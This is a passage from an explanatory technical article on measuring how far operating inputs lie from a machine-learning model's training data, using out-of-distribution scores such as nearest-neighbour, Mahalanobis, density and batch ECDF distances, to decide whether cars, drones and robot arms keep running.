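# Measuring how close operating conditions are to training conditions, and using the measurement to decide whether an autonomous system keeps running

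## What is compared, and why likeness to training data matters

Many components that steer cars, guide drones and recognise images are machine-learning models. Engineers collect examples, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match them. The model then tends to work well on inputs that resemble the examples and less well on others. One way to decide whether a running system should continue is therefore to measure how close current conditions are to the examples. Research on this question has several names, most commonly out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

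Suppose a car steers by camera. Its makers recorded camera images in summer daylight, each paired with the steering angle a human driver chose, and trained a neural network to predict the angle from the image. Those pairs are the training data, and the images the network receives after the car is sold are its operational data. When the sun sets during a trip, contrast falls, oncoming headlights fill part of the frame and the lane markings fade. Nothing has broken, and the network still outputs an angle for every frame. Another component must decide whether the car continues, slows down or returns control to the driver. It has to do this without knowing the right angle, because a component that knew it would make the network unnecessary.

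A related problem has arisen on public roads with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The system includes a component meant to detect degraded vision and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from the US road-safety regulator, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the regulator reviewed, the component failed to detect conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla judged that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's findings concern what the cameras could make out and include no comparison with Tesla's training data. The two matters are separate because glare can blind a camera even if the training set holds many images of glare.

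### What a low test error covers

Before release, the makers of the camera-steered car test the network on images with known steering angles that they did not use to train it. Let P be the distribution that produced the training images, and let R_P(f) be the share of images from P on which the model f errs. The test error estimates R_P(f). If the n test images are independent draws from P, then by Hoeffding's inequality the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of R_P(f) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 1.4 percentage points.

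Evening driving follows a different distribution, Q, which does not appear in the inequality. The evening error rate R_Q(f) could equal the daytime rate or be twenty times as high, and more daytime testing would not narrow that range. In this sense, good test results hold only for data from the same distribution.

An average error rate can hide the problem even when the test set includes evenings. Suppose the network errs on 1% of daytime frames and 20% of evening frames, and a tenth of all driving happens in the evening. The overall error rate is then 2.9%, but the rate is 1% throughout a noon trip and 20% throughout an evening trip. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) make the same point about weather in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. Engineers train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips, but a vehicle will probably meet only one kind of weather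 on any one trip, so its inputs differ from the training mix even in ordinary service.

Engineers compare a vision system's inputs with its training data because there is usually no specification to check them against. Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) observe in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* that the labelled data commonly serves as the specification instead. Distance from the data is therefore an indirect check on correctness.

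### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y can be factored as p(x) · p(y | x) or as p(y) · p(x | y). Distribution shifts are usually named according to which factor has changed.

Covariate shift changes the inputs, p(x), but not the correct output for a given input, p(y | x). The standard example is a change from day to night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) attributes covariate shift to worn or faulty sensors, weather the designers didn't allow for, data collection that left out dangerous situations, and unplanned uses, such as importing a car designed for US roads to Britain. A software mismatch can also cause it, such as when one module assumes Celsius and the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

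Label shift changes how often each answer occurs, p(y), while the inputs for each answer look the same as before. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. Concept shift changes p(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. Their example is a drone whose actuators slowly wear out, so a given command no longer produces the motion that the learned model predicts.

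Semantic shift is a change in what a scene contains, such as a new class of object or a strange combination of familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog shown to a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog, so any answer it gives is wrong. Usage of the term varies. Hodge and colleagues count label and concept shift as semantic shift, and illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower meaning, new content in the scene, which keeps the four kinds of shift separate.

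Comparing operating inputs with training inputs can reveal a shift only if the shift changes p(x). Covariate shift changes p(x) directly. Label shift usually changes it too, because p(x) is the sum of p(y) · p(x | y) over all answers, but each image may look ordinary on its own even when the mix is unusual. A pure concept shift leaves p(x) unchanged, so no distance measure on inputs can detect it. Detecting the worn actuator requires comparing predicted motion with actual motion.

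### Three boundaries

A statement that a system has "left its domain" may refer to any of three boundaries, and they rarely coincide.

The operational design domain (ODD) is a written description of the specific conditions in which a system is designed to function. For automated driving systems, the international standard ISO 34503 (2023), *Road Vehicles*, includes both static and dynamic conditions. For a car at level 5, the highest level of automation, the ODD has no limits. In aviation, Dario and colleagues use an ODD for a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. This ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and a position inside a landing cone between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and within four degrees to either side.

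The region that the training data covers, called the in-distribution region, has no written description. It depends on what the engineers happened to collect, and its boundary is vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured one network's accuracy. It was 93.7% on the originals and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. None of these steps marks where the images leave the training distribution. Rejecting all the images at factor two as out-of-distribution would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. Guérin and colleagues also cite work showing that, in data with as many dimensions as images, even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images in the geometric sense, so only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution.

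Guérin and colleagues define the model scope as the set of inputs x for which the model's output f(x) equals the true answer. Two networks with the same training data share an in-distribution region but will probably have different scopes.

Hodge and colleagues arrange the boundaries as nested regions. The outermost, W, holds everything the real world could present. Inside it lies C, the ODD. Inside C lies M, the part of the ODD that the model represents adequately, and M has holes in it, labelled B, where the model errs all the same. Their illustration is a traffic-sign detector for the European market:

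| Sign | Where it lies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign | Outside C | The makers never intended the car for China |
| A rare European sign | Inside C, outside M | Too few training images show it |
| A sign the model failed to learn | In a hole B inside M | Engineers tuned the training for the best overall score, and this sign lost out |

Measuring distance from the training data has a fair chance of detecting the Chinese sign and the rare one. It is much less useful for inputs in the holes, because training examples can surround them.

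In practice, the nesting is less tidy. Dario and colleagues draw a similar picture but concede that the training data need not, in theory, be tied to the ODD. In the public runway dataset they used, only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images (64%) lay inside the landing cone. The team removed the rest before training and then built a monitor for each boundary. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the cone. Another checked whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges fell within the range of the training images. The third compared values inside the network with those its correct detections had produced during training.

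The runway detector erred on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Each monitor alone caught errors on 4.0% to 4.6% of the images, and all of them together caught errors on 9.7%. The combined figure would have stayed near 4.6% if the monitors had caught the same errors, and would have reached 12.7% if they had never overlapped. So the boundaries differ in a way that matters for safety, at least on this task and with these rather simple monitors.

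Safety engineers therefore want a learned component to receive only inputs that are both in-ODD and in-distribution, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) relies on the surrounding architecture to ensure this. Experts find it increasingly hard to write an ODD for a complex system, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) offers a procedure that derives one from data automatically. This would bring the ODD closer to the training distribution, but an ODD drawn from the same data as the model is less independent of it and will share that data's gaps.

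### Two views of "out of distribution"

Sinha and colleagues distinguish two problems that share a name. The distributional view compares the population P that produced the training data with the population Q that produces the operational data, to determine how far Q differs from P and how the difference affects average error. It suits a fleet manager who wants to know whether winter has made the cars perform worse.

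The other view, which they call functional uncertainty, concerns one fitted model and the inputs on which it is competent. The question is whether to trust the model's prediction on a particular frame. The model may fail on a rare input even when P and Q are identical. Competence also depends on what the prediction is for. For a delivery drone, missing a nearby tree is more dangerous than missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed.

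The views require different measurements. A system can measure a single frame's distance from the training data, but it can detect a difference between populations only from a batch of frames, which takes time to collect. For the car at dusk, an accurate assessment of the last five minutes of driving may arrive too late to help with the next bend.

### False alarms, misses and AUROC

A monitor's error is a false alarm if it raises an alarm when the system would have coped, and a miss if it raises no alarm when the system fails. Eight invented frames from the camera-steered car show how to count these errors. Each frame has a distance from the training data, and a larger distance means the frame is less like that data.

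| Distance | Light | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Day | Right |
| 0.2 | Day | Right |
| 0.3 | Day | Right |
| 0.4 | Day | Wrong |
| 0.5 | Day | Right |
| 0.6 | Dusk | Wrong |
| 0.7 | Dusk | Right |
| 0.9 | Dusk | Wrong |

With the threshold at 0.55, the alarm sounds on the last three frames. The frame at 0.7 is a false alarm and the frame at 0.4 is a miss. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 removes the miss and adds a second false alarm, at 0.5.

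AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Here the positives are the three frames with incorrect steering and the negatives are the five with correct steering, which gives 15 pairs. The frame at 0.9 outranks all five correct frames, the one at 0.6 outranks four and the one at 0.4 outranks three, so AUROC is 12/15, or 0.8. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

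If we instead count the dusk frames as the positives, the same scores give a perfect AUROC of 1.0, because all three dusk frames outrank every daytime frame. Guérin and colleagues object to much OOD research because a detector can separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones almost flawlessly and still let errors through. They argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch.

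AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare failures are. At the 0.55 threshold, the alarm sounds on one in five frames that the car handles correctly. If the car errs on one frame in a thousand, there are about 200 false alarms for each failure, even though AUROC is still 0.8. The problem was less severe for the runway monitors, which together missed errors on 10.5% of images and rejected another 31.1% that the detector had got right, so about three in four alarms were false. Dario and colleagues conclude that this leaves the system available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

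### From an image to a decision

Engineers turn likeness into a decision in several steps. They first choose a representation of the data, because distances between raw images are hard to interpret. They may use a few summary properties, such as brightness, or an embedding, which is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an image internally. This choice limits the later steps, since a representation that discards brightness may hide the difference between daylight and dusk. Next they measure the distance between the operational data, either one input or a batch, and the training data. A distance of 0.6 might correspond to one error in a thousand or one in three, so they use a calibration set of examples kept back from training to convert the distance to an expected error rate. They then set a limit on that rate, based on the consequences of errors and needless stops.

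The last step is to act. As Sinha and colleagues point out, a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitor reports that conditions are beyond what a component can handle. A drone that lands in response to an alarm, for example, still needs a way to avoid busy roads.

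## How far one input lies from the training data

To measure the distance between two camera frames, each frame must be represented as a list of numbers, and the obvious choice is its pixel values. A strip of eight pixels across a dark road, with one bright pixel for the lane marking, might be (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The Euclidean distance between two strips is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. If the car drifts a little and the marking moves by one pixel, two pixels change by 1, so the new strip is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the old one. If the marking vanishes, only one pixel changes and the distance is 1. By pixel distance, the strip with no marking therefore counts as more familiar than the strip with the shifted marking, although the car can steer only by the shifted marking. Brightening the whole original strip by 0.5 also gives a distance of 1.41.

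Pixel-by-pixel distance is less reliable for full-size frames. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If d values varied independently, the squared distance between two random images would grow in proportion to d, but its spread would grow only in proportion to √d, so with this many values almost every image would be about equally far from every other. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, which weakens the effect, but thousands of small irrelevant differences can still add up to more than the few that matter.

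### What an embedding changes

A trained network already computes a shorter list of numbers than the raw input, called an embedding. The largest experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) used an image classifier whose second-to-last layer turns a 224-by-224 image into 2,048 numbers. The last layer uses these numbers to pick a class. Training pushes the embeddings of images in the same class together and those of different classes apart. Moving an object by a pixel should barely change the embedding, while replacing the object should change it a lot.

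An embedding can also place two different kinds of input close together if the network fails to distinguish them. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) uses two public sets of embeddings, AlphaEarth and Tessera, which describe every ten-metre patch of land with 64 or 128 numbers. The paper gives a hypothetical case in which one of these numbers encodes both water and trees. Water could then lie close to the training data of a model trained only to estimate forest height.

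To reduce such mixing, they rewrote each embedding as a much longer list that is mostly zeros. They trained simple models to predict canopy height and elevation, tested them on 88 held-out sets of locations for each target, and checked how well the distance to the five nearest training points ranked the errors. For canopy height, the longer list raised the median rank correlation by 0.17 on AlphaEarth and 0.21 on Tessera. It didn't help for elevation. On AlphaEarth, a random list of the same length and sparsity helped as much as the learned one, so the gain there didn't come from separating concepts better. Even for the same images, how well an embedding works for measuring distance evidently depends on what the model has to predict.

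### Nearest-neighbour distance

The most direct score asks how far away the closest training examples are. Sun and colleagues compute it as follows. They pass every training image x through the network φ, divide the embedding by its length, and store the result:

z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

They treat a new image in the same way to get z*, measure its Euclidean distance to every stored embedding, and sort the distances. The score is the k-th smallest:

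r_k(z*) = ‖z* − z_(k)‖

If only the distance to the nearest training image counted (k = 1), a single stray image would make everything around it look familiar. The team chose k = 50 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Averaging the k smallest distances worked about as well as using the k-th smallest alone.

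The score reflects the density of training data around z*. A ball of radius r_k around z* holds k of the n training points, so the density there is roughly k/(nV), where V is the ball's volume. A larger r_k therefore means a lower density. This estimate assumes nothing about the shape of the data.

The method depends on dividing each embedding by its length. In the ImageNet network, familiar images had longer embeddings than foreign ones, which put familiar images far apart from one another. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test images pass, then report the share of foreign images that also pass, here called the foreign pass rate. Dividing by length lowered this rate from about 99%, which would make the detector useless, to 38%.

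### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, but training data usually spreads much further in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For a classifier, engineers compute the mean embedding μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the embeddings vary around their class means and which components rise and fall together. The distance from z to class c is

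d_c(z) = √( (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) )

and the score is the smallest d_c over all classes.

A case with two features and one class shows the difference. Suppose we describe road frames by brightness b and contrast c, each in standard deviations from the training mean, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 because sunny frames are both bright and full of hard shadows. The formula then reduces to d² = (b² − 1.6bc + c²) / 0.36. Compare a very sunny frame with a foggy one, which is fairly bright but has little contrast:

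| Frame | Brightness | Contrast | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sunny | +2 | +2 | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| Foggy | +1 | −1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

The sunny frame is farther from the training data by Euclidean distance, but the foggy frame is farther by Mahalanobis distance. The sunny frame follows a pattern in the training data and the foggy frame breaks it, although neither of the foggy frame's values is unusual alone. Nearest-neighbour distance would probably also rank the foggy frame as farther, because if the training frames follow a Gaussian distribution with this covariance, they are about 16 times denser around the sunny frame than around the foggy one.

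The Mahalanobis distance method, which Müller and Hein (2025) credit to Lee and colleagues (2018), assumes that every class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein tested this assumption on 44 image classifiers in *Mahalanobis++*. Two accurate classifiers had foreign pass rates of 31.3% and 58.2% on the same foreign images. In the worse one, the lengths of the embeddings varied far more, within and between classes, than Gaussian clouds would allow. Dividing each embedding by its length before fitting the means and covariance lowered the average foreign pass rate across all 44 classifiers from 42.5% to 34.9%. Nearest-neighbour distance averaged 48.9%.

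This contradicts the earlier result from Sun and colleagues. On an ImageNet classifier with ordinary training, they found that nearest neighbours let through 54.7% of foreign images and Mahalanobis distance 87.4%. Much of the apparent advantage of nearest neighbours probably came from normalising the embeddings. In one of Müller and Hein's tests, on a similar network trained to pull images of the same class together, plain Mahalanobis distance let through 95.5% of foreign images, nearest neighbours 47.0%, and Mahalanobis distance on normalised embeddings 44.5%.

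There may be no score that works best everywhere. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many scores on several architectures and graded the out-of-distribution datasets as near, mid or far by their distance in the embedding of a separate network, CLIP. For convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between the top classes did best on near datasets, and scores based on the geometry of the embedding became more competitive as the shift grew. The ranking also varied with how tightly a network's embeddings cluster by class. Using only measurements of this clustering, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could predict a shortlist of good scores for an architecture that had not been used to fit the predictor. On average, the best score on the shortlist had a 55% to 80% smaller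 shortfall from the ideal choice than the strongest single fixed score.

### Random network distillation

A third method stores no training examples and fits no distribution. It uses two small networks that take the same input. Engineers set the weights of the first, the target g, at random and never change them. They train the second, the predictor f, to reproduce the target's outputs on familiar data. The score is the remaining error:

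s(o) = ‖f(h(o)) − g(h(o))‖

where o is the robot's observation and h(o) its embedding. The target's outputs mean nothing in themselves. But the predictor has practised copying them only on familiar inputs, so its copy tends to be good there and to go wrong elsewhere. Nothing guarantees this. A predictor that had learned to copy the target everywhere would make no errors and detect nothing.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a failure detector for robot arms. The policy is the network that turns camera images into movements, and h is its image encoder, kept frozen. The predictor has six layers and the target has four, so the predictor has enough capacity to copy the target. They argue that anomalies in the policy's embedding indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw observations, though their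 main comparison includes no score computed from raw pixels. They add up the scores over a window of recent steps because these policies often recover from a brief anomaly. In a comparison with another score, a detector that judged single steps flagged most of the successful runs.

Across five tasks, the distillation score alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.67. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so 0.5 is chance. The alarms came, on average, 18% of the way through the maximum episode length. Some early alarms were of little use. On PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, they came after 2% of the episode, but balanced accuracy was 0.55, close to chance.

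Combining the distillation score with a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its next movements raised balanced accuracy to 0.78. But *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that an alarm based only on elapsed time matched or beat the combined system on four of the five tasks. Successful runs end at the moment of success, while failed runs often continue to the time limit, so an alarm that goes off late catches mostly failures. Li and colleagues then looked only at runs still in progress a quarter of the way to the limit, where elapsed time alone scores exactly 0.5. The distillation score alone reached 0.575 on one task and 0.650 on another, so it carries some information about coming failure, but less than the whole-run figures suggest.

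### Density models and their blind spot

Nearest-neighbour distance estimates density indirectly, whereas a density model fitted to the training data assigns each input z a probability density p(z) directly. The score is −log p(z), which is high for unlikely inputs. The Gaussians used for Mahalanobis distance are a simple density model, since for a single Gaussian −log p(z) equals d²/2 plus a constant, where d is the Mahalanobis distance. Neural networks can represent more complicated distributions. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each input to a few numbers and reconstructs it, which yields an approximate likelihood. A flow model learns a reversible mapping between the data and Gaussian noise.

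These scores often work. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that, for several types of model, prediction errors grew as test points became less likely under the training data. For robot arms, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) introduced logpZO, a flow-based score computed by running an embedding backwards to noise and taking the squared length of the result. It performed best of the candidates in that paper. In the five-task comparison by Römer and colleagues, its balanced accuracy was 0.69, slightly above that of random network distillation.

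But density models can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than the data they were trained on. In the best-known case, which Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019, models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. A detector based on those likelihoods would have rated the house numbers as especially familiar and accepted them.

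A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows how this can happen. Its density is highest at the centre, where all coordinates are zero. A typical draw has a squared length near 1,000, so its density is lower than the centre's by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰. Almost no draws land near the centre, because that region has almost no volume. Any input the model maps there receives a better score than every genuine example. House numbers are smoother and less varied than CIFAR-10 photographs, which plausibly puts them nearer the centre. In principle, the squared length used by logpZO has the same weakness. One remedy is to flag inputs with suspiciously high likelihood as well as those with low likelihood.

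The problem remains when distance is measured between embeddings instead of pixels. Müller and Hein found that black or single-coloured images produce little activity in a network and therefore short embeddings, which plain Mahalanobis distance tends to accept. They ran 17 tests with simple artificial images and counted a test as failed if more than 10% of the images passed. Plain Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on three networks. With normalised embeddings, it failed none. This matters for vehicles because a covered camera lens produces this kind of image.

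### A distance scaled by the training data

We can't interpret a nearest-neighbour distance of 2.46 until we know how far apart the training examples are. Environmental scientists measure soil or vegetation at tens or hundreds of sites, train a model on variables such as temperature and rainfall, and predict values for a whole continent, including mountains where nobody took a sample. Their standard way to compare these distances is the dissimilarity index, which Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed in *Predicting into unknown space?* to show where such a map can be trusted.

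The calculation begins by subtracting each variable's training mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies each variable by its importance in the trained model, so that variables the model ignores hardly count. For a new location, it finds the Euclidean distance d_min to the nearest training site and divides this by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training sites:

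DI = d_min / d̄

The dissimilarity index (DI) divides a location's distance from its nearest training site by the average distance between training sites. In one example, the nearest site is 2.46 away and training sites are on average 2.29 apart, so DI = 1.07. An index of 0 means that the location has the same properties as some training site. An index above 1 means that the location is further from its nearest training site than training sites are from each other on average.

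The "area of applicability" consists of all locations whose index is below a threshold derived from cross-validation. In cross-validation, scientists split the training data into folds, train a model on all folds but one, and test it on the remaining fold, repeating this for each fold. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the same index for every training site, using the nearest site in a different fold. They tried several thresholds in 972 simulated mapping tasks where they knew the true values. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training indices, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average.

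Later work uses a different threshold. According to *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package, the 2021 journal version sets it at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) applies the same rule to a map of the Carpathians.

In one simulation with 50 sites, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual error, or 0.62 without the importance weights. Disagreement among the model's 500 decision trees, the usual measure of uncertainty for this type of model, didn't follow the actual errors. Conditions were favourable because the simulated quantity depended only on the variables the model received. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship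 where the variables predict poorly, and they note that a distant location may still have a small error. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) also finds that cross-validation results match a map's true accuracy better inside the area than over the whole map.

The choice of folds strongly affects both the area and the estimated error. In a second simulation, 500 sites lay in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, almost every site had a near-duplicate in another fold, which gave a small area and an estimated error of 0.021. Keeping each cluster whole gave a larger area and an estimate of 0.039. Both estimates were roughly right, since the true errors within those areas were 0.024 and 0.043. Consecutive video frames are also near-duplicates. A threshold for the camera-steered car set by comparing frames from the same trip will be so strict that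 most new trips fall outside it, so all frames from a trip should go into the same fold.

The index uses only the nearest site, so it cannot distinguish a location near one isolated example from a location with many examples at the same distance. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) describes local point density, the density of training samples around a location, as a complementary diagnostic. The software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) computes both the index and local point density.

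### Which score and which layer: a comparison on robots

Most of the image-recognition results above measure how well a score separates foreign images from familiar ones. In *DistAL*, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) tested whether a score separates a robot's failures from its successes, which is closer to deciding whether the robot should keep running. They needed a training signal for a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. To choose one, they ran a policy called π0.5 on two simulated benchmarks and on two real tasks with a pair of robot arms, pulling the lid off a pen and unplugging an ethernet cable.

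Three of their scores use the same features, taken from the policy's image encoder before the language model processes them. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the ten closest training observations. A fourth score applies that calculation to the image features the language model outputs, and a fifth measures how much 16 sampled movements differ from one another. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure, averaged over the four settings, for whole runs and for single time steps.

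| Score | Whole run | Single step |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, image encoder | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| VAE likelihood, image encoder | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis, image encoder | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Variation among sampled movements | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Nearest neighbours, after the language model | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Changing the layer lowered the score more than changing the formula did. On the same features, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.11 lower than nearest neighbours on whole runs. Taking the features from after the language model lowered the nearest-neighbour score by 0.25. On one simulated benchmark that score fell to 0.31, meaning failed runs tended to lie closer to the training data than successful ones. O'Mahoney and Havoutis suggest that the language model weakens the visual signal. In image classifiers, Sun and colleagues also got better results from the second-to-last layer than from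 a smaller layer after it. A layer that works in one network is thus a poor guide to the right layer in another, so engineers have to test several.

The comparison with Mahalanobis distance is less conclusive. O'Mahoney and Havoutis don't report whether they normalised the features, although normalising made a large difference for image classifiers. They also don't explain what they used as classes, and a robot policy has no obvious ones. They tested only one base policy and describe their smaller differences as statistically unresolved.

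Episode length may also inflate the figures. In the study's plots, every distance compared rises during a run, even a successful one. If failed runs last longer, they contain more late frames and will have a higher average distance for that reason alone. Li and colleagues did not examine this study, but their clock would be a good way to check for this effect. The measurement also did poorly on the pen task, with a single-step AUROC of only 0.56. There the robot often grasped the lid correctly and then slipped, which the cameras barely show.

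### What to measure distance from

A company that buys a large pretrained model often doesn't have the training data, which this section has so far used as the reference. The data may be secret, and even public data may run to billions of images. Engineers use four substitutes, and each changes what the distance means.

The first is the data from the last stage of training. O'Mahoney and Havoutis adapted π0.5 to their robot arms with 50 human demonstrations per task, and they presumably measured distance from data of this kind rather than from everything the model had seen before. Benson and colleagues likewise measured distance from the training points of the small model that predicts canopy height, although far more imagery went into the embeddings. This choice is sensible because the small model learned the link between embedding and canopy height only from those points.

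A record of successful runs can also stand in for the training data. Römer and colleagues used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and needed no access to the policy's training data. The score then measures distance from conditions in which the system has worked, which is arguably closer to what an operator wants to know. But ten runs cover very few conditions. If all ten took place on one sunny afternoon, an ordinary evening would score as unusual even if the policy had trained on thousands of evening examples.

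A public dataset can also substitute for the actual training data. Müller and Hein measured every distance from ImageNet's training images, although many of their 44 classifiers were first trained on other, larger datasets. An image far from ImageNet may closely resemble one in those datasets, so the classifier might handle it well despite the large distance.

If the training data is available but too large to use in full, a random sample may be enough. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of ImageNet, about 13 images per class, and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. The foreign pass rate was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% using all the images. But a random sample preserves common conditions better than rare ones. If a type of scene had 100 training images, a 1% sample would include one of them on average, and none more than a third of the time.

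### Storage and computing time

Nearest-neighbour distance needs the most storage, because it keeps an embedding for every reference example. Mahalanobis distance keeps only the class means and the covariance matrix. The sizes below assume ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, 2,048 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number. Sun and colleagues measured the times per image, which include the network's own computation.

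| Score | Storage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, all images | 10.5 GB | 10.3 ms |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% sample | 0.1 GB | 7.0 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.025 GB | 35.8 ms |

The classifier's ordinary confidence score also took 7.0 ms, so searching the 1% sample added no measurable time. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms to process each frame, and Mahalanobis distance as measured here would take longer than that. It was probably slow because of how it was implemented. If engineers transform the embeddings by the covariance matrix once in advance, each new image needs about 6 million multiplications, while comparing the image with every ImageNet embedding needs 2.6 billion.

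The memory and compute needed to score an input with random network distillation or a density model don't grow with the reference set, because only the network weights are stored. Distillation takes one pass through each of two small networks. A flow-based score such as logpZO is slower because it follows the path from embedding to noise in a series of steps, each requiring a pass through the network.

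## How far a batch of operational data lies from the training data

Suppose nine in ten training frames for the camera-steered car show daylight and the rest show dusk or night. A single dusk frame has an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance because the training data contains similar frames, but random draws from that data would almost never produce a hundred dusk frames in a row. We can use a batch to measure how common each kind of input is and how widely the inputs vary. This can also help us detect faults, such as a frozen camera that keeps sending the same ordinary picture.

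The drawback is the time needed to fill the batch and compute the distance. At 30 frames per second, 120 frames take four seconds to collect, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared scores for single images with tests on batches. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate on the collection of aerial photographs it was trained on and 84.4% accurate on another collection. Six single-image scores separated the two collections only moderately, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally detected the change more often as the window grew, and one had a high detection rate even with 16 images. The detection rates cover only windows from the second collection, so they don't show how often the tests would raise an alarm on images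 like the training data.

### Distances between distribution functions

Many distances for a single feature, such as brightness, start from the empirical cumulative distribution function. For a sample of n values, this function gives the share of values no larger than x:

F(x) = (number of values ≤ x) / n

The empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) of a sample of n values rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/n. F_P is the ECDF of the training data, and F_Q is the ECDF of the batch. *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (Dowd, 2020) explains several ways to summarise the gap between them.

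The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap at any x:

D = max |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)|

It always lies between 0 and 1. The related Kuiper distance adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other. This helps when the batch has the same average as the training data but a wider spread.

The Cramér-von Mises distance adds up the squared gaps at every value z in the two samples combined:

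CvM = Σ (F_P(z) − F_Q(z))²

A moderate gap over a wide range can therefore count for more than a large gap at one point. Dowd's version adds absolute gaps, but the standard version adds squared gaps, and software usually multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on the sample sizes.

The Anderson-Darling distance weights each squared gap by its position in the combined sample, whose distribution function is H:

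AD = Σ (F_P(z) − F_Q(z))² / (H(z)(1 − H(z)))

The sum leaves out the largest value, where the divisor is zero. The divisor is 0.25 at the median and about 0.01 at the 1st percentile, so a gap at the 1st percentile counts about 25 times as much as an equal gap at the median. The weights compensate for sampling noise, which is greatest near the median. *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Test with Distribution Function Constraints* (2016) presents both distances as one formula with different weights.

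The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx

It has the same units as the feature. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) describes it equivalently as a difference between quantile functions. For two samples of equal size, this means sorting both, pairing the values in order and averaging the differences.

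SafeML's *Python quick start*, a guide to software for monitoring classifiers, includes ten numbers that can serve as an example. Here they represent the brightness of five training frames (0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and five operational frames (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

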